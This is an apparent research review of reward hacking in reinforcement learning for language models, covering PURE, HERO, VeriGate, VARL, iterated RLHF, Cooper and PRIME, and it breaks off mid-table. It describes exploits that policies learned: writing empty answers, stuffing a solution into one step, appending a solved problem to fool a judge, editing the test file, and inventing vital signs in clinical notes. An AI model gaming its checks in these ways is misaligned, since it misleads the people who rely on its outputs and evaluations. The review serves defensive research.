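PURE needed only 800 answer keys, but over 500 steps it used them to check about 25,600 solutions, which would be expensive if a person had to judge each one. PURE also picked its 800 problems at random, and selecting them deliberately might make a small number of answers more useful.

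### A repeat in which the anchor failed

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeats the three arms with PURE's code, three random seeds and two different process reward models. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K, as PURE's did, but started from a general 14-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The other used the same solutions without correctness labels, and learned from a language model's judgements of many solutions at once.

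Adding checked answers on 10 per cent of the problems did not stop any of the three policies from exploiting the human-labelled reward model. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy began exploiting it earlier than it did without the checked answers. The policies eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which the reward model scored at about 0.65.

Although the checked answers were too weak an anchor with the first reward model, they were unnecessary with the other. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies trained with it finished all 532 steps without signs of exploitation, even with no checked answers. Adding the checks barely changed the larger policy's accuracy, which averaged 54.3 per cent on three benchmarks without them and 54.1 per cent with them.

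The difference seems to come from the labels. When the researchers trained a third reward model by the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised one, Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to write empty answers, but instead exploited the reward by putting the whole solution into one long step. The researchers suggest that a larger checked share or different weights might have helped, but they tested only 10 per cent and equal weights.

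*Linking Process to Outcome* reports a more favourable result for mixing learned rewards with checked answers. Its PURE runs averaged 42.2 per cent on six benchmarks without checked answers and 46.7 per cent with them. The combined evidence supports adding some checks, but the amount needed to keep a run stable depends on the reward model, and an amount that works in one run may not work in another.

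### The exploits that remain

Most of the surviving exploits involve writing less. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so "Thank you." or a blank line can score as an acceptable opening. If nothing follows, that score is also the minimum across the response's steps. In the 2026 repeat, Qwen2.5-7B learned a milder version under the unsupervised reward model. It wrote one correct opening sentence, such as the two cases of an absolute-value equation, and stopped. These fragments scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Adding the 10 per cent of checked answers didn't prevent this either.

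The baseline can also push the policy in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues at first subtracted the other solutions' average step score once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1, so the policy learned to write the whole solution as one very long step. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

Repetition caused a different kind of failure in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process scores doubled, where training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, none of the solutions with correct answers were highly repetitive. Then some were, and the collapse followed within five updates. The answer check couldn't catch these solutions because their final answers were correct, and the process reward model's training data contained no such repetition.

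Cheng and colleagues conclude that these solutions caused the collapse, but this is uncertain because giving them a reward of 0 instead of 1 hardly helped. They explain that the policy switched to near-synonyms that their repetition detector missed. The repetition could also have been an early symptom of a collapse with another cause, such as the doubled process scores, which halved the relative weight of the checked answers.

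They suggest retraining the process reward model as the policy changes, or using one that writes out its reasoning before it judges. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge of the second kind, which reads the complete solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this judge and no checked answers averaged 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent when trained on checked answers. But the policy found a new way to exploit the judge, by appending an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this with strict format rules, including requiring a single answer with no text after it. When they rewarded the share of correct steps directly, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps, much as Gao and colleagues' policy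 had done.

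## HERO and VeriGate: limiting where the learned score can act

In PURE, a high enough process score can outweigh the verifier's verdict, which a gate is meant to prevent. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) keeps learned scores within one narrow range for answers the verifier accepts and another for answers it rejects. VeriGate uses learned scores only when the verifier has rejected every answer to a prompt.

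### The trouble with a plain sum

A verdict is always 0 or 1, but a reward model's scores have no fixed range. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using only the scores of AceMath-RM-7B, a reward model for mathematics. On problems whose answers are hard to check, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. A one-point verdict has little effect beside scores that large, and a mixing weight that balances the two signals at the start will not balance them later.

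GRPO's standardization adds to the problem because the signal with the larger spread dominates the group's standard deviation. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generation, reports that this made it extremely hard to find a good weight for combining a preference score with a pass-or-fail checklist. The imbalance can also go the other way. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to improve analog circuits, notes that the gap between valid and invalid designs can mask the differences among the valid ones. Both studies therefore normalize each signal separately, but a high learned score can still outweigh a failed check if the two are then added.

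Tao and colleagues tried plain sums of the learned score and the verdict, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verdict. Accuracy on easily checked benchmarks was 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 per cent, compared with 58.3 for the verdict alone. They describe the plain sum as destabilizing, but accuracy didn't collapse in these runs, and the reward model added almost nothing. Too much weight on the learned score can't be the whole explanation, since the run with the most weight on the verdict did worst.

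### HERO's two ranges

For each prompt, HERO first splits the sampled outputs into accepted and rejected ones. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately on each side, which Tao and colleagues call *stratified normalization*:

u = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

rejected outputs: r = −α + 2αu

accepted outputs: r = (1 − β) + 2βu

Here, s is an output's learned score, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among outputs with the same verdict. Rejected outputs get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. The ranges don't overlap if α + β is less than 1. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the rest.

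The table applies this to a made-up group of six with α = β = 0.1. It compares the resulting advantages with those from adding the raw score to the verdict.

| Output | Verdict | Learned score | Advantage, plain sum | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 6 | +1.12 | 1.10 | +1.60 |
| B | right | 2 | −0.22 | 0.90 | +1.18 |
| C | wrong | 7 | +1.12 | 0.10 | −0.49 |
| D | wrong | 5 | +0.45 | 0.05 | −0.59 |
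| E | wrong | 1 | −0.89 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| F | wrong | −1 | −1.57 | −0.10 | −0.90 |

The plain sum makes two wrong answers more likely and a right one less likely. HERO reinforces both right answers and discourages all the wrong ones, though it discourages C less than F. The rescaling ignores how far apart the scores are, so if a group had only two rejected answers, with scores of 3.00 and 3.01, it would still put them at opposite ends of the range.

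#### The prompt weight

HERO then multiplies every reward in the group by a weight that depends on σ, the standard deviation of the learned scores for that prompt:

w(σ) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

σ̄ is a running average of σ over recent prompts. With the default settings (w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5), a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a spread 0.5 above average gets 1.89. The idea is that a prompt has more to teach when its answers differ in quality. But an exploit that earns one answer an absurdly high score also increases the spread, so the prompt would get more weight for the wrong reason.

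It's unclear how the weight takes effect. Tao and colleagues' formula multiplies the reward by the weight, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then cancel it, just as the division cancels a mixing weight when every answer fails. They call the step advantage reweighting, so they may have applied the weight after standardizing. The weight would also survive in Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, as *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) explains.

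α cancels in the same way when the verifier rejects every answer, so HERO then gives the same advantages as training on the reward model alone.

### Results on easy, hard and mixed problems

Tao and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, and trained it on three sets of 2,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on four automatically checked benchmarks and on two where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the averages were 48.2 and 47.1.

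| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify benchmarks | Hard-to-verify benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

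HERO did best in every comparison, but its lead over the better baseline was only about two points after training on hard-to-verify problems. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier rarely accepts an answer to those problems, so many groups contain only rejected answers. That fits how HERO calculates rewards, since it does no more than the reward model in such groups. But the pattern was reversed with a second policy, OctoThinker-8B. On the easy-to-verify benchmarks, HERO led by 5.6 points after training on hard-to-verify problems and by 2.0 after training on easy ones.

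The label "hard to verify" is also imprecise. Tao and colleagues sorted problems by whether a generated solution passed the automatic check. A solution can fail because its answer is awkwardly formatted or wrong, so the "hard to verify" set probably includes many problems that are just hard to solve.

The reward-model baseline's scores also call for some caution. In a plot of training on hard-to-verify problems, its accuracy on MATH-500 falls from about 75 per cent at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. The results table gives 79.6 per cent on the same benchmark, presumably from a checkpoint before the collapse. The baseline's scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are also identical for training on hard-to-verify problems and training on mixed problems, which suggests a copying error.

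#### Changing the ranges and the weight

The best range depended on the training problems. In the next table, the hard-to-verify scores come from HardVerify-Math alone, a benchmark of 250 problems.

| Range | Easy training: easy benchmarks | Easy training: HardVerify-Math | Mixed training: easy benchmarks | Mixed training: HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
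| 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 58.8 | 71.4 |
| 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 | 58.1 | 69.6 |

A narrow range for the learned score works better when the verifier is reliable, and a wider one helps when more answers fail the check. Under standard GRPO, α, which sets this range, cancels in groups where every answer is rejected, so any real benefit from widening it would have to come from groups that contain both accepted and rejected answers.

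In HERO, using the learned scores to rank answers the verifier rejected helped more than using them to rank answers it accepted. After training on easy-to-verify problems, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was 62.2 per cent with no learned ranking, 65.2 with ranking among accepted answers only, 68.4 with ranking among rejected answers only, and 73.2 with both. HERO therefore gains most from the learned scores on answers to which the verifier gives the same verdict.

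Removing the prompt weight lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 60.8 on the easy benchmarks and from 73.2 to 69.4 on HardVerify-Math. The second drop amounts to about ten questions and must be due to chance if standardization did cancel the weight. A reward model with 72 billion parameters raised accuracy to 62.8 on the easy benchmarks but lowered it to 71.4 on HardVerify-Math, so the size of the reward model doesn't seem to be the main limit.

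Tao and colleagues also checked how well the reward model agrees with the verifier. In a typical group from one training step, an accepted answer had about a 92 per cent chance of outscoring a rejected one, although in 13.7 per cent of groups the ranking was close to random. But HERO already uses the verifier's verdict to place accepted answers above rejected ones. It depends on the reward model to rank answers within each of those two categories, and testing this would require partial-credit labels.

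### VeriGate: step scores for groups with no right answer

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a stricter gate with a process reward model. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the policy learns from the verdicts alone. If every answer is right, the group contributes no learning signal. The step scores matter only when every answer is wrong. VeriGate then adds up the scores from each step to the end of its solution and standardizes the sums across the group:

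cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,last

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − mean(c)) / std(c)

Here rᵢⱼ is the score of step j in solution i. The mean and standard deviation cover every step of every solution to the prompt.

The same sums made PURE's training collapse when few answers were checked, and standardizing them doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. Suppose one solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another has six steps that each score 0.5. The sums for their first steps are 2.4 and 3.0. If the group contains only these two solutions, their first steps get advantages of +0.89 and +1.63, so the longer solution's first step is reinforced more, even though each of its steps scored lower than every step in the shorter one.

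Agrawal and colleagues prove that multiplying every sum c in the group by the same positive number, or shifting every sum by the same amount, doesn't change the advantages, so a trick with that effect doesn't help the policy. But a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score raises the first sum of a ten-step solution by 1.0 and that of a three-step solution by only 0.3, so the proof doesn't cover it. The proof also doesn't cover a trick that appears in only some of the answers, which is how an exploit would normally begin.

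#### How often the gate opens

VeriGate falls back on its learned signal when a group has no right answer, and such groups are common. Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of prompts with zero reward before and after one pass through the training data with ordinary GRPO.

| Policy | Problem set | Before (%) | After one epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 45.6 | 39.9 |
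| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DAPO-MATH | 79.2 | 77.5 |

At these rates, the process reward model would guide the update on about 40% of MATH prompts and 80% of DAPO-MATH prompts. The share of zero-reward prompts fell substantially faster with VeriGate than with ordinary GRPO.

The best evidence for the gate comes from adding it to two methods that use step scores. The figures are the smaller policy's average accuracy on six benchmarks. GRPO on verdicts alone scored 24.8.

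| Use of step scores | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Summed from each step onwards (VeriGate) | 21.7 | 27.8 |

With the gate in place, step-level credit added only about one point. Agrawal and colleagues report that relative gains over GRPO averaged about 20 per cent for the smaller policy and 12 per cent for the larger one. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points respectively. More than two-thirds of the smaller policy's gain came from a single benchmark, AMC.

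#### Wrong answers with high process scores

Agrawal and colleagues also counted wrong answers that the process reward model scored highly. VeriGate produced substantially fewer of them than training on the multiplied step scores did, across a wide range of cut-offs for a high score. At higher cut-offs, VeriGate's share of these answers approached that of ordinary GRPO, which never trains on the process scores.

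They then scored both policies' solutions with a second process reward model, Math-Shepherd, that neither policy had trained on. The policy trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on its own reward model but 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had apparently learned its reward model's quirks much more than VeriGate had. But both policies answered fewer than 2 per cent of these problems correctly, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not come with more correct answers.

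### VARL: a gated score that keeps changing

HERO and VeriGate use reward models that stay fixed during training. VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), a method from July 2026, retrains its learned part throughout. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates whether a person or the policy wrote an answer. The reward is

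R = v × D

where v is the verdict and D is the estimated probability that a person wrote the answer. Rejected answers get zero, so the discriminator needs to learn only from the policy's accepted answers and the human examples.

An ideal discriminator gives an answer with a certain feature a score of h / (h + p), where h is the feature's frequency in human answers and p is its frequency in the policy's. If a trick appears in 2 per cent of human answers and 1 per cent of the policy's, the score is 0.67. If the policy starts to use it in half its answers, the score falls to 0.04. A fixed reward model would keep giving the trick the same reward however common it became.

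Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks:

- **Fixing bugs.** Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as with unit tests alone. The policy trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, whereas VARL's edits were about as small as human ones.
- **Writing stories.** The win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training without the discriminator won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human ones. The "verifier" here was a language model's preference, so the gate had no ground truth behind it.
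- **Arithmetic with a flawed check.** The policy could pass by editing the file that tested its answer. With the flawed check alone, it did so more than 96 per cent of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

In the arithmetic task, cheating increased around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognize cheating once it became common. Another language model wrote the examples, and 10 per cent of them included cheating. A policy that imitated them perfectly would cheat about that often, so the formula for an ideal discriminator doesn't fully explain the 1 per cent.

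Multiplying the two signals was important in this task because when Damani and colleagues added them instead, a cheating answer kept its point for passing even after the discriminator had identified it. On the bug fixes, multiplying and adding worked about equally well.

A reward that changes during training can also make training less stable. When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead helped. Damani and colleagues say engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

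### What a gate guarantees

In all three methods, a rejected answer can't earn more than an accepted one in the same group. What else determines the update depends on the group:

| | HERO | VeriGate | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers rejected | Learned scores | Step scores | No signal |
| Some accepted, some rejected | Verdicts, then learned scores within each side | Verdicts | Verdicts multiplied by the discriminator's scores |
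| All answers accepted | Learned scores | No signal | Discriminator's scores |
| Reward for a wrongly accepted answer | At least 1 − β | 1 | Can fall almost to 0 |

The guarantee covers the order of rewards, but doesn't ensure that every rejected answer becomes less likely. In a HERO group of eight with one accepted answer and α = β = 0.1, the accepted answer gets 0.9. If one rejected answer scores far above the other six, it gets 0.1 and the others get close to −0.1. The group mean is then about 0.05, so the high-scoring rejected answer is above average and is slightly reinforced. With α = β = 0.05, this can't happen in a group of eight, but it can in a group of 16, the size used for OctoThinker-8B.

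HERO and VeriGate don't limit exploitation of the learned reward model when the verifier rejects every answer. The policy can learn to write the kinds of wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, and because all prompts share the same parameters, this behavior may spread to problems it could otherwise solve. HERO's published training curve shows stable accuracy over 300 steps, but only on easy-to-verify problems, where training on the reward model alone was also stable. A harder test would be a long HERO run on the hard-to-verify problems where training on the reward model alone collapsed by step 150. VARL avoids this risk by learning nothing from groups with no accepted answers, so it can't help with problems that the policy never solves.

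A gate also inherits the verifier's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a verifier that checks only the end of an answer, so a policy that copies a partly wrong hint earns the same reward as one that solves the task. With β = 0.1, HERO would give an answer copied from such a hint at least 0.9, and even a perfect reward model could put it only 0.2 below the best accepted answer. VARL can remove nearly all of the reward, but only if the examples mostly show the intended behaviour and the discriminator can distinguish that behaviour from copying. Without such examples, a developer has to find these errors by checking accepted answers more thoroughly.

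Automatic checkers also often reject correct answers. In Tao and colleagues' test on 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems, one version of the checker accepted 68.4 per cent of the correct answers and another only 38.6 per cent. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected answer above the other rejected ones, but the answer's reward still can't exceed α. If the group also contains accepted answers, training will usually make the wrongly rejected one less likely.

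## Iterated RLHF: retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Gates and schedules limit the damage that a reward model's errors can do, but they leave the errors in place. A developer can instead spend new ground truth on correcting the reward model and go on training against it. This is usually called *iterated RLHF*, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each round has three steps:

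1. Sample outputs from the latest policy and have people compare them.
2. Retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, often together with the old ones.
3. Train the policy against the retrained reward model.

### Labels throughout the run, or only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained policies to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the true score. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one. A reward model was trained on their choices while the policy was trained on the reward model's predictions.

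The labels arrived at a declining rate. On Atari, the reward model first learned from 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. After that, the rate was roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far. The rate halves by frame 5 million and falls to a tenth by frame 45 million. A run of 50 million frames would therefore get half of its later labels within about the first 12 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start but also needed to keep correcting it as the policy reached new situations. They trained it on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old ones wouldn't drown out new ones.

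"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested collecting every label at the start of training, which worked poorly. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long and repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained policy loses most of its points, so its clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of scoring.

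This comparison shows that some labels should come later, but it doesn't test the declining rate against a constant one. Later labels also don't always matter. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of the method on text that retrained the reward model 19 times during 2 million training episodes, each time on all the labels collected so far. Labels gathered during training were important for summarization but not for simpler tasks about style. Updating the reward model with new labels may be worthwhile mainly when training takes the policy well beyond what the first labels covered.

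### Why a fixed reward model gets worse

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how far training can shift a policy towards outputs that a fixed reward model overrates. It assumes that training with a KL penalty reaches its ideal result, in which an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score). A larger β means a weaker penalty.

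Suppose a share ε of the starting policy's outputs is bad, and the reward model scores each bad output higher than a good one by γ. After training, the bad share is

ε × exp(βγ) / (1 − ε + ε × exp(βγ))

With ε at 1 per cent, it grows as follows:

| βγ | Bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 80% |

The reward model is the same in every row. It looks accurate on the starting policy's outputs but is wrong about most of the outputs in the last row. A hundred labeled outputs from the starting policy would include about one bad one, so retraining on them might not fix the error.

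Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove a more general bound:

quality lost ≤ (β / 2) × C × Var(h − r)

Quality is the true reward h minus the KL penalty, and the loss is relative to training on h. Var(h − r) is the variance of the retrained reward model's error on the distribution the labelled outputs came from. C measures how badly that distribution covers the policies that training might produce. If one of those policies produces an output 40 per cent of the time and the labelling distribution contains it 0.4 per cent of the time, C is at least 100. Labelling the current policy's outputs is one way to keep C small.

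### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the most thorough test of iterated RLHF. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did in their work on the overoptimization curve. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 410 million for the policy and 70 million for most of the reward models it helped train.

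In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They varied what each round inherits from earlier ones:

| What carries over | Options | Most robust option |
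|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds pooled |
| Reward models | Latest only; average or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy's starting point | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a blend of earlier starting point and latest policy | Original fine-tuned model |

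In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy moved more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, every way of combining the preference data kept the score positive at those distances, as long as the policy restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. After the fourth, a small gap between the trained reward model and the gold model remained under every design. The distributions of the two models' scores also diverged again at high KL in every round, so a small gap in average score can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs.

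#### Pooling the preference data

Pooling gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest lead between about 50 and 200 nats. It needs no extra labels, since every option collects 1,000 comparisons per round. But it takes more compute, because the four reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, for a total of 10,000 instead of 4,000.

The other two options help separate the effects of data quantity and freshness. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in round four than the first reward model did with the same number, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as the quantity. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest data alone. Much of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from having more comparisons, and less from including old ones.

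Christiano and colleagues discarded old labels, which seems to conflict with this result. They trained one policy continuously, so it was less likely to return to its early behaviour. A policy that restarts from the original model each round repeats its early behaviour, so the old comparisons remain relevant. Neither study tested this explanation.

Combining reward models was not an adequate substitute for pooling at the smallest model size. With 160-million-parameter reward models, however, averaging their scores or taking the minimum came close to the pooled result by round four. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

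#### Early mistakes that later rounds could not repair

Continuing from the latest policy was the riskiest choice. Some policies exploited the first reward model and didn't recover when the next round used a better one. They exploited the reward model again in round two, and their average gold scores never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policies' outputs had become less varied. If a policy rarely writes good answers, the new reward model has few to reinforce.

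The blended starting point is

startₖ = (1 − η) × startₖ₋₁ + η × policyₖ₋₁

where each term is a set of model weights and η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1, it is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Blending improved steadily on average but couldn't rescue the seeds with the worst exploitation. It did better with the larger reward model, probably in part because that model was harder to exploit early on.

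Restarting from the original model avoids inheriting the damage, but it throws away most of the policy training. Four rounds take 24,000 steps, but the final policy is trained for only 6,000 of them. The earlier policies affect the final one only through the comparisons made on their outputs.

More rounds might not remove the remaining gap. *Performative prediction*, a theory of models that change the data they are later tested on, gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Wolf and colleagues note that RLHF generally violates one of these conditions, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. People would also probably label less consistently than their gold model did, since people tire, contradict themselves and change their standards.

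### Updating the reward model at every step

When a program can check the answers, a developer can update the reward model at every training step without waiting for people. Two methods from 2025 do this for mathematics, and both were tested against a frozen reward model.

#### Cooper

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule-based checker to keep a reward model up to date. On a benchmark of mathematics answers, about 96 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of the correct answers. The reward model reads the reference answer and can recognize more of the correct answers.

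At each step, the reward model alone scores the policy's answers, and the policy learns from those scores. For each question, Cooper then picks one answer that the checker accepted. A language model rewrites it to reach a wrong result, and the checker confirms that the result is wrong. The reward model trains on the pair using the same loss as for human preferences, treating the correct answer as the preferred one.

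Cooper doesn't use the policy's own rejected answers as examples of wrong answers. In Hong and colleagues' test, 204 of the 738 answers the checker rejected were correct, so more than a quarter of such examples would have been mislabeled.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
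| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy collapsed around step 120 while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around 0.5. Cooper gained 19 points over the frozen model but only half a point over the checker alone. It therefore makes the reward model safe to use on questions with answer keys, but these results don't show much need for a reward model there.

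The frozen reward model scored 89.4 per cent on a fixed benchmark before training, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout. Two reward models with nearly the same static accuracy produced very different policies. It isn't obvious how the updates closed the exploits, since the reward model never trains on the answers that fooled it as examples of wrong answers. Hong and colleagues didn't test less frequent updates, which might work just as well.

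#### PRIME

PRIME trains a process reward model without step labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use a second language model as the reward model and define the reward of each token as

reward of a token = β × log(reward model's probability / reference model's probability)

Here β only scales the rewards. With β at 0.1, a token to which the two models assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 gets a reward of 0.11. If they assign 0.2 and 0.4 to the next token, its reward is −0.07. The token rewards add up to the score of the whole answer, and PRIME trains this score to predict whether the answer is correct. A verdict on the final answer therefore also adjusts the token rewards.

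PRIME updates the reward model at every step on the policy's latest answers and their ground-truth verdicts. The policy's advantage adds the reward model's token rewards to the verdict, so ground truth affects the policy directly as well as through the reward model's training data. The reward model starts out identical to the reference model, which makes every token reward zero at first, and the learned score gains influence only as the reward model learns from verdicts.

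Cui and colleagues measured how accurately each reward model distinguished the current policy's right answers from its wrong ones. A reward model trained in advance on 500,000 additional examples started with high accuracy, which gradually fell when they froze the model and rose when they kept updating it. The updated version also produced a better policy. Starting the reward model as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with no separate training, worked better still. They suggest this is because such a reward model learns only from the policy's own outputs.

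Updating the reward model took 151 seconds of PRIME's 680-second step, and a step without the reward model took 531 seconds. PRIME reached the same training reward as training on verdicts alone in 40 per cent of the steps, so it needed about half the time despite slower steps. These figures weaken the objection that retraining takes too much compute, which DeepSeek raised for its own much larger runs. But PRIME and Cooper both assume that verdicts take almost no resources to obtain, and neither shows how few would be enough.

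### Spending labels early, evenly or late

When people supply the labels, a developer must decide how many to collect in each round. Christiano and colleagues compared gathering labels throughout training with gathering about the same number at the start, but neither they nor the other reward-model studies above tested how to divide a fixed total between rounds. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, where they divided a labelling budget over several rounds in increasing, constant or decreasing amounts. Their results favoured decreasing amounts and counted against increasing ones.

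This study used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The result may still carry over, because DPO treats the policy's log-probability ratio as an implicit reward, much as PRIME does. But DPO experiments can't show what happens when a policy trains for thousands of steps against a reward model between rounds of labels. The labels also came from a gold reward model.

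The choice of pairs also affected whether further rounds helped. Pairs with nearly equal implicit rewards kept bringing improvement, while randomly chosen pairs brought little or none. The implicit reward agreed with the gold model on only about 55 per cent of the nearly equal pairs, so labelling them corrected more errors.

Wolf's experiments give two more reasons to collect labels early. An early mistake can be permanent if the policy continues from round to round, and later rounds bring smaller gains. Early labels are also used more often when data is pooled. In a four-round run, a label from the first round trains four reward models, while one from the last round trains only one. Collecting all the labels at the start is still a mistake if they come only from the starting policy, as the Pong runs showed. Early labels are less urgent if the policy restarts from the original model each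 round, because a bad first round wastes computing time but doesn't damage the final policy.

#### What each round costs

Every round has a fixed cost for retraining the reward model and training the policy again. If the budget is B, a label costs c and each of k rounds has a fixed cost F, the number of labels is

n = (B − kF) / c

Take a made-up budget of $10,000 and labels at $1 each:

| Rounds | Labels if a round costs $500 | Labels if a round costs $2,000 |
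|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5,000 | over budget |

At $500, four rounds reduce the number of labels only slightly, and fresher comparisons could easily make up for the loss. At $2,000, four rounds leave 500 labels each, and two rounds may be better. In the Atari experiments, a day of computing cost about $25 and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so the two costs were similar. Labeling can cost more than computing when it requires careful experts, and less when the model is very large. Waiting for labels also costs money, and the 2019 text experiments paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

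These results support using a large first batch and smaller later ones, and first retraining the reward model before the policy has had time to exploit it heavily. The right size for the first batch is unclear.

Some repairs don't require retraining the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps a preference reward model as the main signal and has a language model look for new exploits in the policy's outputs. It turns each exploit into a written criterion, and a judge penalizes outputs that match. The method can prepare new penalties while training continues, which avoids the fixed overhead of a round. But it relies on a language model to recognize exploits, so it adds no ground truth unless someone checks the criteria.

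#### Labelling what a trial policy writes

A developer can also get the benefit of late labels early by training a trial policy against the unrepaired reward model, labelling some of its outputs, and then training the real policy once. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose this as a cheaper alternative to repeated rounds. They give extra weight to the trial policy's rarer outputs, because a policy tends to concentrate on whichever error pays best. Labels on its typical outputs might correct that error and miss the next one. (Labels can also go directly into the policy's reward, as in an audit.)

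The idea was tested on writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, even when those signs were invented. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric using just eight labelled notes, and the policy then trained for 128 updates against the revised judge.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
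|---|---|---|
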